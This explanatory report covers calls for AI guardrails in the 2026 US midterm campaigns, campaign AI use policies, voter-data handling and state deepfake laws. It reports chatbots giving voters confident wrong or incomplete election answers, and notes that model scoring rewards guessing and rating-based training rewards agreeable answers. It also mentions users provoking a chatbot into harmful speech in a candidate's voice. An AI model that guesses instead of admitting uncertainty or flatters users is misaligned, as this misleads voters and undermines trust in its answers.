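# Calls for Campaign AI Guardrails in the 2026 US Midterms

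## What the July 2026 column asked of campaigns

An AI guardrail is a rule or technical limit that a political campaign places on its own use of artificial intelligence. Several people in the American campaign trade called for such guardrails before the 2026 midterms. One of the most specific calls was *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, a July 2026 column by Tom Carroll in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for campaign professionals. Carroll is co-founder and chief executive of Convos, which sells campaigns an AI system for texting with voters. He wrote the column before the election on 3 November, so his statements about that autumn were forecasts.

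### From fake ads to wrong answers

Carroll starts with deepfakes, which had taken up most of the public debate. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they never did. The 2026 cycle had several prominent ones. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, described an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, appears to dance with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. In another, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Democratic candidate James Talarico appears to read his old social media posts aloud.

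Carroll thinks the fear of such videos has a real basis, and he mentions the growing number of state laws against them, but he complains that the discussion stops there. He has a point that deepfakes get much of the attention, even among political consultants. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 65 percent of consultants put deepfakes among their top three worries about AI in campaigns. Only 15 percent said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI in their own work.

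Carroll argues that AI will spread from video into routine campaign work, such as writing texts and fundraising scripts, answering voters' questions, coordinating volunteers, and summarizing information for staff. He is concerned about what happens when it answers voters directly. A candidate can disown a fabricated ad, but a wrong answer about where to vote, whether someone is registered or what identification they need is much harder to detect and more likely to keep that person from voting. Campaigns already sign off on their ads, mailers and fundraising appeals, and Carroll sees no reason they should be less responsible for a message because a machine wrote it. Because the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write a new rule on AI in campaign ads, he expects no help from Washington soon and argues that campaigns, parties and technology companies will have to set the limits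 themselves.

Carroll's argument depends mostly on the step from AI ads to AI answers to voters' questions. A wrong answer is plausibly harder to catch, because opponents and reporters watch television ads, while the only person who reads a texted answer is the voter who didn't know it. But Carroll cites no case of a campaign's system sending a voter to the wrong place. His contrast with ads is also less clear than he suggests. The target of a fake can disown it, but the denial may never reach the people who saw the fake. The Texas ads came from a campaign and a party committee that had no wish to disown them. Carroll is therefore comparing an attack by somebody else with a campaign's own mistake, and one can take the mistake seriously without considering it worse than the attack.

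### The rules

From this argument Carroll draws a short list of demands. Spread over several paragraphs in the original, they come to this:

- The campaign owns every message that goes out in its name. That includes texts that AI drafts, answers that AI gives, and the use staff make of AI summaries of voters' concerns.
- When something goes wrong, the campaign corrects it.
- The system answers from approved material (documents that the campaign has cleared for the purpose) and from verified public information.
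- It does not pull answers from the open internet.
- It does not invent policy positions.
- It does not give legal advice.
- It keeps records that campaign staff can review.
- It stops and passes sensitive or unexpected questions to a person, a step known as escalation.

The boundaries Carroll calls uncomplicated are simple as principles, but some are hard to implement. The ban on legal advice is one example. A voter who asks what identification to bring is asking what state law requires, and Carroll treats that as a basic question a campaign must get right. If the same voter adds that their license has expired and their name has changed since they registered, the answer starts to look like legal advice. In the column, Carroll does not say where the line falls, who verifies the "verified public information", or how software should recognize a sensitive question. He also does not require campaigns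 to test the system before voters use it, which is odd given how much he worries about confident errors.

### Why a language model gives wrong answers

The systems at issue are campaign chatbots, which are language models that exchange texts, calls or web messages with voters on a campaign's behalf. A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) is in a stretch of text. It adds one of the likelier words and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the program by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to the words that actually follow. Further training, partly on human ratings, makes the program answer questions rather than just continue text. The basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts. For that, an operator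 has to add a web search or supply documents along with the question.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* observes that large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, and attributes the difference between these errors and hallucinations to the kinds of pattern in the training data. Spelling is regular, and the same words recur millions of times. The address of one precinct's polling place may appear in only a handful of documents, some of them left over from the last election. No rule lets a model work out that address from others, though it can produce an address in the right general format.

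Developers could in principle train a model to admit that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's explanation, argues that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of naming the right polling place. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" would score better. Most influential tests use the first scoring method, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

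Other explanations differ on how far the problem can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. It also points to the human ratings used in later training, which reward agreement because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. More hopefully, it cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof matters less to a campaign than it might seem, because it covers all possible questions and doesn't establish how often a model errs on the few dozen that voters actually ask.

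There is some evidence on that narrower matter, but it comes from consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test of six of these products, each asked 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states with web search switched on. Twelve percent of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and about another 16 percent were basically correct but left out something a voter could use. All but one of the chatbots told Arizona voters they had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but the 2026 rule was five calendar days. One product twice gave the wrong election date, 4 November. The researchers picked states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national error rate is probably lower.

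A second test looks more reassuring. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026) reports that verifiable factual errors in ChatGPT's answers fell from 8.2 percent in autumn 2025 to zero that winter, and in Google's from 6.9 percent to zero. Answers were still often incomplete, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 percent of them. The two results can both be right, because this study covered two products rather than the June test's six and used different questions and a partly different set of states. Together they suggest that outright falsehoods are becoming rarer in the better products but that omissions, a risk Carroll's phrase "confident errors" doesn't cover, are more persistent.

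The June test also bears on his rule against the open internet. Answers that cited no source were by far the worst, and only about a third of them were complete. Cutting a chatbot off from the web therefore helps only if the campaign gives it better sources, and speeches and policy papers will not include details such as Arizona's signature deadline.

### Who does the work in a campaign

Carroll's rule that the campaign owns every message needs stating because campaigns generally don't write all their own messages. A campaign is a temporary organization with a candidate, a manager, a small paid staff and a changing body of volunteers. The staff decide what the candidate stands for in public and approve what goes out. Consultants, who usually serve several campaigns at once, do much of the specialized work in strategy, polling, advertising and digital outreach. Both guests in Campaigns & Elections'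 August online discussion of AI, *Election Briefing* (2026), came from outside consulting firms. Vendors sell tools such as texting platforms, chatbots and access to the voter file, a database of registered voters with their contact details and voting history.

Researchers who study how campaigns use AI talk mostly to people outside the campaigns. Tech Policy Press' *How are political campaigners in the US using generative AI* discusses an interview study of twelve consultants, three vendors of political AI tools and one candidate.

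One text from a chatbot can involve all of these people. Convos sets up an AI agent using candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details from the client, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. A person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies, as the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The underlying language model may come from another company. If the chatbot names the wrong polling place, the cause could be an old document from the staff, a mistake in the vendor's setup or a hallucination, but the voter sees only the candidate's name. Carroll's rule makes sense here because it gives the voter one party to hold responsible, even if the people behind the message blame each other.

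### Carroll's commercial interest

The rule also suits Carroll. He asks technology companies to help set the boundaries, but names only the campaign as the owner of the messages. Read strictly, this makes the customer responsible for every message a voter receives from the vendor's product.

The rest of the list resembles a description of Convos's product. The company's chatbots draw entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News. In an earlier column, *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll had already told campaigns to decide who is responsible for each incoming text, how quickly someone reviews it and whether to log or escalate it. A campaign manager looking for a product that met the July rules would find Convos among the top options. The company had a commercial interest in that outcome, since it worked with 10 campaigns in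 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Carroll told NPR in July that it had reached roughly half that target.

Carroll's interest in the matter does not make these rules wrong, and there is some sign that they reflect common practice among vendors. A rival chatbot, IONCandidate, also works from a campaign's official platform and approved messaging and passes sensitive conversations to staff. Yet Subtext, one of the two companies behind it, advertises it as requiring no "manual oversight". Carroll's insistence on records that staff can review appears stricter, at least on paper.

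Carroll's interest shows more clearly in the July column's omission of any rule requiring chatbots to tell voters they are chatbots. Convos encourages its clients to disclose this in the first text, and its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people talk longer and more meaningfully when they know. Carroll told Deseret News that AI outreach will work only if campaigns are open about it. He seems to believe in disclosure, which makes its absence from his list of requirements more noticeable. A requirement would bind every client, including those who would rather not disclose.

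Carroll also rejects bans. He writes that calls to keep AI out of campaigns altogether ignore political reality, because speed and scale decide elections and campaigns will use whatever provides them. A ban would also end his business. His prediction that campaigns would use AI held up reasonably well. Days before the vote, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "pretty against AI" even though his campaign was texting voters with chatbots.

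The commercial case for scale is a little inflated, however. In a September column, *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Missey imagines a campaign that texts 100,000 people and gets 20,000 replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another AI texting firm, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, which would mean 5,000 to 10,000 replies in Missey's example. That is still far more than a small staff can answer well.

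Carroll does not consider banning only some uses of AI. A campaign could let AI draft emails and summarize data but keep it out of conversations with voters. He separates these uses himself, calling drafting the easy part and direct contact the harder frontier. The academic paper *The use of AI by election campaigns* similarly distinguishes between drafting, where AI already lowers costs, and programs that respond to a voter's own arguments, which are new. Carroll needed to explain why campaigns shouldn't limit AI to tasks like drafting, and the fact that they will use AI somehow doesn't explain that.

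### Other calls in the same months

Josh Justice, who runs the peer-to-peer texting company Peerly, told NPR for its 12 July story that he does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He accepted AI for data analysis and for guiding volunteers. He thought a disclaimer would make a chatbot much better but would defeat the purpose of texting. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive campaigns, worried about false information and about users who provoke a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Approved material gives some protection against false information. For provocation, Carroll offers mainly escalation and a record to read afterwards. Both critics have a commercial stake, since AI texting competes with the services they sell.

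Other vendors wanted fewer restraints than Carroll did. In *Embrace AI*, also published in Campaigns & Elections, Robert Tatterson, whose company Amygdala sells AI replicas of voters for testing messages, complained of "hysteria" about AI. He mentioned ethical rigor in passing but proposed no rules. In October the magazine ran *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), which called for a common standard of transparency. It focused on ads, which Carroll thought had already crowded out other subjects. Two days after the vote, Bayar (2026) took up Carroll's own subject in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warning that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

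Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to direct election policy at Facebook, gave the most practical advice of the period in June, before Carroll's column. In her newsletter Anchor Change, she told campaigns without a written AI policy to stop and write one. A third of the professionals she had surveyed had none. Her reasoning, which she summed up as "governance before crisis," was that a campaign can settle these matters far more easily in advance than with a reporter waiting for an answer. Harbath does not sell a chatbot, and she includes a requirement that Carroll omits, that a chatbot identify itself to the voter. She also starts earlier in the process than he does, with which tools staff may use, what voter data they may put into them and who must review the output before the campaign releases it.

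## Writing a campaign AI policy

Betty Fleming's *Sample AI Use Policy* offers about a thousand words of possible wording for a campaign that takes Harbath's advice and writes an AI policy. It appears on the help site of Defending Digital Campaigns, a nonprofit that gives political campaigns free and low-cost protection against hacking. The sample opens with a warning not to just copy it and hand it to the team. Many of its clauses have blanks for names and tools, and much of its value is that a manager has to make decisions to fill them in. The sample also reflects a security organization's interests, with more about data and accounts than about voters.

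### Finding out what staff already do

Before a campaign can set rules, it needs a list of everything its staff use AI for. The sample policy skips this step and starts with permitted uses. The nonprofit's wider guide, Defending Digital Campaigns and Microsoft's *Secure AI Toolkit for Campaigns* (2026), includes it. In *Introduction*, Fleming quotes Microsoft's advice to "discover how AI is being used within the organization." A manager who asks only who writes with AI will get an incomplete list. Harbath complained in Anchor Change that people focus on drafting and overlook research, targeting, monitoring and synthesis, where AI also affects what a campaign does.

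Two surveys from the spring of 2026 indicate what such a list would probably contain. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports the larger one, for which the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) invited its members by email and text to answer questions online between 7 and 15 March. Of the 213 who answered, 57 percent used AI for work at least once a day, up from 34 percent of 200 members a year earlier. ChatGPT was the most common tool in both years, used by about three-quarters of respondents. But Google's Gemini rose from 28 to 51 percent and Anthropic's Claude from 10 to 42 percent, so a list of approved tools written in 2025 would have needed rewriting within a year.

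When the pollsters asked where AI had been most valuable, 38 percent chose drafting proposals and internal or client documents, and 37 percent chose summarizing research, news or transcripts. Fewer members used agents, which are AI tools that carry out several steps by themselves, such as browsing the web or managing files. Thirteen percent actively used them, and another 26 percent had experimented with them.

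The AAPC gives a margin of error of 6.7 points, but that strictly applies to a random sample, and these members chose to answer. Self-selection is unlikely to explain a 23-point rise in daily use. The makeup of the respondents is a bigger limitation. Fifty-seven percent were owners or partners of a firm, and 38 percent were in or around Washington, so the survey provides little information about field organizers who use free chatbots on their personal phones.

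Harbath's survey is closer to the campaigns themselves but much smaller, with 68 campaign professionals taking part. She ran it online in May with fellow newsletter writers and consultants Eric Wilson, Kyle Tharp and Amanda Elliott. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 59 percent used AI to draft copy, 53 percent used it to make ad creative (the images, video and wording of ads), and 33 percent had no AI policy of any kind. Anchor Change adds that 23 percent used it to analyze voter data and 18 percent for chatbots or automated replies to voters.

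Harbath's survey of 68 people shows that working without a policy is common in this group, but the sample is too small to show how common. Even with a random sample of that size, the plausible range would be 22 to 44 percent. This sample wasn't random, and people who answer a newsletter's survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are. The survey may therefore overstate both how much campaigns use AI and how many have a policy.

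### The difference between the parties

Harbath's most quoted finding is that Republicans generate more AI content, while Democrats do more to govern it. The percentages in Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* fit a sample of 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans, so readers can estimate the headcounts behind them.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Generate images, video or audio | 25% (7 people) | 61% (19) |
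| Make ad creative | 39% (11) | 68% (21) |
| Draft emails, fundraising copy and speeches | 50% (14) | 71% (22) |
| Have a formal AI policy | 32% (9) | 10% (3) |
| Have no AI policy | 21% (6) | 52% (16) |

The gaps in image-making and in having no policy are probably not due to chance alone, but their size is very uncertain. The 30-point gap in having no policy could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 53 points. Harbath connects the Democrats' rules with worry about voters, since 61 percent of Democrats were concerned about a backlash, compared with 52 percent of Republicans. Those percentages represent 17 Democrats and 16 Republicans, which is far too little evidence for that explanation.

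The first half of her finding has better evidence. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The claim that Democrats govern AI more still depends on evidence from a few dozen people.

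The partisan gap is also narrower outside content creation. In the AAPC survey, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic consultants used AI daily, up from 44 and 28 percent in 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would do most of the AI use in 2026, which was a good forecast for ads but a poor one for consultants' everyday work.

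### A responsible person and a list of tools

Under the sample policy, a campaign names an AI lead. The lead or the campaign manager approves AI content for outside use and decides whether information is confidential when staff are unsure. Staff may use only listed tools and must request any additions. They must also protect their accounts with multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. Without these clauses, each staff member can sign up for a different chatbot on a personal account, and when someone leaves or loses a password, nobody knows what the account contained.

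The Democratic National Committee (DNC) has an unusually simple list of approved AI tools. Its staff may use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, but may not use ChatGPT or Claude, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported in the spring. A DNC official explained that Gemini integrates well with the committee's existing tools, and said staff use of AI had gone up this year under the policy. The official did not claim that Google protects data better than its rivals do, but the convenience has some security value, since staff who stay inside one company's system need fewer new accounts and the committee has fewer contracts to read. The committee was already using Google's AI in 2024 to find patterns in voter registration records, according to ABC News' *Nervous about falling behind the GOP*.

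The rule covers the committee's staff, not the party's campaigns. In Harbath's survey, 82 percent of Democratic professionals used Claude, which the committee bars. The DNC sought a wider agreement in 2024, asking several influential party committees to sign guidelines on responsible use. *Democrats want agreement on using AI* (Merica, 2024) describes the draft as modest. Campaigns would check AI's work, protect against bias and avoid misleading content. The effort failed, according to the headline of another version of the story, AP's *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere* (2024).

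Anyone who fills in the sample policy's list of tools also has to read each company's rules. The sample lets staff use AI to write first drafts of fundraising letters and social media posts, but forbids content that breaks a tool's terms of service. If ChatGPT is on the list, those two clauses probably conflict. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit creating campaign emails, texts and posts at scale, and they prohibit individualized messages even if a person checks them before sending. OpenAI allows internal memos, summaries of polling and help with a speech that a person will deliver.

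Many campaigns seem to ignore these restrictions or be unaware of them. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and two said in their filings that they had used it for advertising (excerpted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026). When the Post's reporters tested ChatGPT in the summer, it wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers. It refused the same request in September, and it both wrote and refused to write a fundraising email on the same day. A campaign that relies on lax enforcement could lose the tool in the last week of October, because OpenAI can restrict accounts that break its rules.

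Anthropic also had a blanket ban until its *Usage policy update* replaced it with narrower bans on deceptive uses and on voter and campaign targeting. Because the companies' rules differ, it makes more sense to approve a tool for particular tasks than in general. For example, a list could permit ChatGPT for research memos and another tool for fundraising email.

### Who checks the output

The sample policy makes anyone who uses AI responsible for the output. The author checks facts and sources and tells the reviewer how much AI helped. The AI lead or manager must then approve anything that leaves the campaign. Telling the reviewer matters because an editor who knows that a model wrote the first draft will look for invented statistics, which are less common than clumsy sentences in drafts that people write.

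The sample requires the same "thorough" review for a tweet and a television script. AI in Politics' *Model AI Use Policy*, a template for Democratic campaigns, requires more review where a mistake would do the most harm. A named person reviews everything public. Legal and financial texts, paid media, donor messages and anything in the candidate's voice need a second reviewer. The candidate or another principal must also personally approve anything in the candidate's voice. But the template gives internal summaries little protection, so a manager may move money between counties because of a summary that nobody compared with the original reports.

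The sample has no clause on chatbots, a large gap compared with Carroll's July column in Campaigns & Elections, which has rules on approved material, records of exchanges with voters and passing difficult questions to a person. Taken literally, the sample's review clause would ban most chatbots, because a person must check all AI content "prior to publication or dissemination" and no one reads a chatbot's replies before the voter does. A campaign that adopted the sample and then hired Carroll's company would need to write an exception for automated replies and decide what kind of checking will replace review in advance.

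The clause on incidents also covers only reporting within the campaign. Staff must immediately report lost data, a suspicious link someone clicked, or a tool that produces false or offensive output. The stated aim is to fix the problem rather than assign blame, which makes sense because a frightened employee will keep quiet, but the next paragraph threatens violators with dismissal, which may undo some of the reassurance. Carroll wants the campaign to correct its mistakes, but the sample has nothing about telling a voter who received the wrong answer. Carroll's column, however, doesn't mention passwords, approved tools or what data staff may enter, so a campaign that followed only his rules would also have a poor policy.

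### Binding outside firms

The sample policy is weakest on vendors. It applies to all staff, while vendors should know about it "where appropriate" and respect its spirit, which a campaign can't enforce. Much of a campaign's AI use happens at outside firms, and those firms also give attackers a way in. Michael Kaiser, who runs Defending Digital Campaigns, warned in IT Brew's *How IT pros secure political campaigns in an age of deepfakes* that an attacker could send a fake vendor invoice carrying malware.

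Good lists of questions for vendors already exist outside politics. A questionnaire from the civil liberties organization ACLU (2025) asks for all documentation of a system's accuracy, including how the vendor measured it. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) pairs each group of questions with notes on what a good answer contains and what the buyer should get in writing. Putting a vendor's assurances in writing turns them into obligations. A campaign's contract should at least name the AI tools and subcontractors that will handle its data, forbid them to train models on it, and set a deadline for reporting a leak. The AI in Politics template adds that consulting firms need the client's consent before using AI with the client's brand, voice or data.

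The contract should set a separate date for deleting the campaign's data, because campaigns shut down soon after the election and a vendor that discovers a leak in January may have no one left to notify. A campaign has some chance of getting such terms because consultants are used to questions about AI. In the AAPC survey, 56 percent of consultants had clients or prospective clients who asked about their use of AI. A first-time candidate for county office has less bargaining power than a Senate campaign and may have to choose among standard contracts.

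### The voter file

The hardest decisions concern the voter file. Some of its contents, such as names, addresses and whether someone voted, are public records in many states. The information a campaign adds is more sensitive. Someone who told a canvasser how they would vote did not expect a chatbot company to store the answer. The New York State Democratic Committee's rules classify a voter's candidate preference, views on issues, and history of volunteering or donating as proprietary data.

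Voter data can leak most easily when a staff member exports a list and uploads it to a chatbot to sort it. The sample policy prohibits entering names, addresses or phone numbers into third-party or public AI tools. Party rules may also prohibit this. The Texas Democratic Party's *Appropriate VAN Usage* requires data from VAN, the Democrats' voter-file software, to stay inside VAN or authorized connections to it, and the party approves exports case by case. State law may further limit the use of registration records, and ActBlue's *TargetSmart Data Use Addendum* makes users of the data firm TargetSmart solely responsible for complying with those limits.

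Harbath thinks campaigns can safely analyze voter data with AI if they use enterprise versions of the tools, which companies sell to organizations. She writes that these versions do not train on what customers enter, while consumer versions often do. This matters because a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of the text it was trained on. The AAPC's figures suggest that many small firms use consumer versions. Among firms with one to five people, 76 percent had individual subscriptions and only 14 percent paid for enterprise or custom tools, compared with 61 percent of firms with more than 25 people that had enterprise or custom tools.

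Even under an enterprise contract, the company still receives the campaign's data and may keep it for a time. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* notes that hackers have broken into OpenAI and that a court has ordered the retention of data. A company's promise not to train on the data doesn't remove either risk. So besides turning off training wherever the tool allows it, the campaign should check how long the company stores uploads, who can open them and how to delete them.

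Agents raise a different problem because they can change the file as well as read it. In August NGP VAN (2026), the company behind VAN, announced a connection between its databases and AI tools such as Claude, with controls on what each user may do. It was still in closed beta, available only to selected customers. In the demonstration on NGP VAN's *Looking to work smarter with AI?*, an invented mayoral campaign uploads a list of 847 contacts from an October fundraiser and asks Claude to tag them all as phone-bank volunteers. Claude validates the list, reports no errors, asks for confirmation and submits the job. The validation evidently concerns the format of the rows, and neither Claude nor the campaign raises the question of whether these people had offered to make phone calls.

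This is a good argument for giving an agent read-only access, at least at first. It also shows why the sample forbids staff from connecting AI tools to campaign systems without express permission. Zapier's *NGP VAN MCP*, which is separate from the official connection, also lets AI tools add tags and canvassing results to people's records.

Staff can usually do an analysis safely with much less data than they would otherwise upload. For example, a campaign that wants to know where turnout among voters under 30 fell most between the last two midterms can count voters by precinct and age group inside VAN, then give the AI tool only the totals, so no names leave the database. Staff should merge very small groups first, because a count for a precinct's only 19-year-old voter identifies that person. If the question requires individual records, the AI can write a formula or a short program from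 a description of the columns, and a staff member can run it on the campaign's own computer. Someone should then check a few totals against the original data.

Removing the names from a full export is a poor substitute, since an address or birth date combined with a voting history can often identify the voter. OpenAI allows data analysis for campaign operations but forbids using its services, even through a secure account, to decide which voter should receive which message. That targeting is a large part of what campaigns want from a voter file.

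### The cost for a campaign with three staff

A campaign of three people may find most of this excessive. Defending Digital Campaigns has met the same reaction to its other help. IT Brew's *For political campaigns, even free cybersecurity is still a tough sell* (2024) quotes Kaiser as saying that it has to be very easy, so that it takes little time away from winning. Even a free template takes an afternoon to read and adapt, and time is scarcer than money here. The National Democratic Training Committee (NDTC) offers another ready-made policy, so a small campaign does not have to write one from scratch.

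A small campaign can use a much shorter version of the sample policy. By a rough count, eight of the sample's blanks are for the name of someone to contact or to give permission, and a three-person campaign would put the same name in all of them. Staff can list their AI uses in one conversation. The remaining policy fits on a page: the one or two tools staff may use and for which tasks, a ban on entering voter or donor records, a second person to read anything public, and whom to call when something goes wrong. Logs, formal training and a separate incident review can wait.

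The ongoing work is approving messages. If the manager reviews 20 AI-assisted posts, emails and texts a day at three minutes each, that takes an hour, and in the last weeks the manager will be tempted to approve them unread. Much of this work is not new, since someone should read a campaign's public messages whoever drafted them. But AI increases the number of drafts, and a small campaign may do better to send fewer messages than to pretend it reviewed them all.

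Enterprise tools are harder to justify for a campaign this small. One congressional committee in Washington state reported spending $220.70 on ChatGPT, according to The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs*, and a customer that small will not negotiate special terms. The cheapest protection is to keep the voter file out of AI tools. VAN can already produce counts and cross-tabulations, so a local campaign loses little but convenience, while a leaked supporter list would take its three people far more time than the policy would.

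## Checking an AI-generated ad against the law

A campaign's AI policy can require a second person to approve every ad, but that person also has to know whether the ad is legal. In 2026 that depended on the state, the office at stake and the date. The usual starting point is a list of state laws on deepfakes in political messages, kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that serves state lawmakers. The list covers only some of the laws that affect a campaign's use of AI.

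### How many states have a law

NCSL counted 19 states with laws on political deepfakes in September 2024. The following April, its policy associate Adam Kuckuk told Vermont legislators that the total had reached 23, an increase he called fast (Kuckuk, 2025). In *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, reports that it was 31 by June 2026. Twenty-eight of those states have disclosure laws, which allow deepfakes in political messages if they carry a notice that AI was used. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban certain election deepfakes even when they carry a notice.

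The figure of 31 includes two states, California and Hawaii, where courts had struck down the laws. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) maps NCSL data that show laws in effect in the other 29 on 23 June. A campaign that saw California marked as struck down could wrongly conclude that it no longer had to disclose AI in its ads there. The ruling against California's broader law left in place a separate law that requires candidates and political action committees to make that disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

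Other trackers give different totals, mostly because they count laws differently. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, from a consumer advocacy group that wants more of these laws, lists enacted bills in 33 states as of 15 June 2026. One of them is Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. Without Massachusetts, the enactment dates on the list match NCSL's earlier totals of 19 and 23 but give one more state than NCSL in 2026. The extra state probably has a more general law that also covers political ads, which one tracker counts as an election law and the other doesn't.

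Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gives 28 states for January 2026, which matches Public Citizen's dates only if Ballotpedia still includes Massachusetts. News reports also go out of date quickly. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* calls Maryland the 30th state. This is consistent with NCSL's count of 31 because Louisiana passed its law a few weeks later.

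Two counts can match but include different states. In January, Ballotpedia also counted three states whose bans had no exception for labeled material, but Maryland didn't pass its ban until May. Ballotpedia's third state was apparently California, where a court had already blocked the law.

### What a campaign lawyer asks

A campaign's lawyer has to check an ad against the law of each state where it will run, starting with whom the law covers. Utah's disclosure rule applies to candidate committees, political action committees, issue committees, parties and anyone else who spends a campaign contribution, while Oregon's has no such limit, according to a survey for the Wyoming Legislature (2024). The lawyer also has to check which offices the law covers. Louisiana's law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress needs no notice there.

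The next step is to check the kind of media. These laws generally cover images, audio and video that falsely show a real person. Louisiana's also covers printed material, and a second Louisiana law covers campaign calls. Many laws also require the media to be realistic. According to a memo for the Montana Legislature, Indiana's applies to media that a reasonable person couldn't recognize as altered. Under that standard, a cartoon of an opponent wouldn't be covered, but a lifelike video of the opponent at a news conference might be.

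Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, object that AI changes too much to define in a statute. A narrow definition lets a liar switch to another tool, and a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. This is a good criticism of a law that depends on which technology was used. It applies less to Maryland's law, which Langehennig describes as covering AI "or other digital tools" and which depends on whether the result falsely depicts someone and looks or sounds genuine.

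The third question is whether the campaign had the required intent. Minnesota's law applies to people who know that material is a deepfake and intend to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. It doesn't cover a voter who shares a video believing it is real. A campaign nearly always meets both conditions, because it knows how it made its own ad and makes attack ads to influence elections.

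The lawyer then checks whether the ad falls within the period the law covers. Ballotpedia found that more than half of the states with these laws apply them only within a set number of days before an election. Vermont and New Mexico use 90 days, so their window for the 3 November general election opened on 5 August. Montana counts 60 days back from the start of voting rather than from Election Day, while Maryland's ban applies all year. A primary has its own window, so an ad may run after the primary's window has closed but before the general election's opens. These time limits also explain how a state with a ban can still see a lot of deepfakes. Texas passed its ban in 2019, but this cycle's Cornyn and Talarico ads there didn't necessarily break it, because it applies only within a certain number of days before an election.

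If the law requires a notice, it may also specify the wording. Vermont's notice must state that digital technology manipulated or generated the media and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur," according to State and Federal Communications (2026). A small "made with AI" label wouldn't meet that requirement. Some states also prescribe font sizes, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Colorado also requires the file's metadata (information stored in the file that viewers don't normally see) to include a notice, the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time. A campaign has to record those details when it makes the ad, because a consultant may not be able to reconstruct them weeks later.

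The notice's legal effect also varies by state. Some states require the notice, and leaving it out is the violation. In others it is an affirmative defense, so the person who ran the ad has to raise the defense and show that the ad carried the notice. A campaign in one of those states should keep a copy of the ad exactly as it ran.

Most states exempt satire and parody, and most let news broadcasters show deepfakes in genuine reporting, often with a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. But campaigns can't always rely on the satire exemption. Minnesota's statute has none. New Mexico's requires the AI disclaimer on some political ads even when they are satire, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A campaign that wants viewers to believe a video also can't credibly defend it in court as satire.

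Finally, the lawyer asks what the penalties are and who can bring a case. The Montana memo lists civil penalties in Indiana, Oregon and Utah and criminal ones in New Mexico. In Vermont, repeat violations can bring fines of up to $15,000 (Vermont Legislature, 2026). Minnesota can bar a convicted candidate from holding office. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, in most states the candidate in the deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, in California anyone can sue, and in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

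For a campaign in October, the right to sue may matter more than the fine. An opponent who can go straight to a judge may get the ad taken down before the election, while a prosecutor may still be reviewing the complaint by then.

### One video in three states

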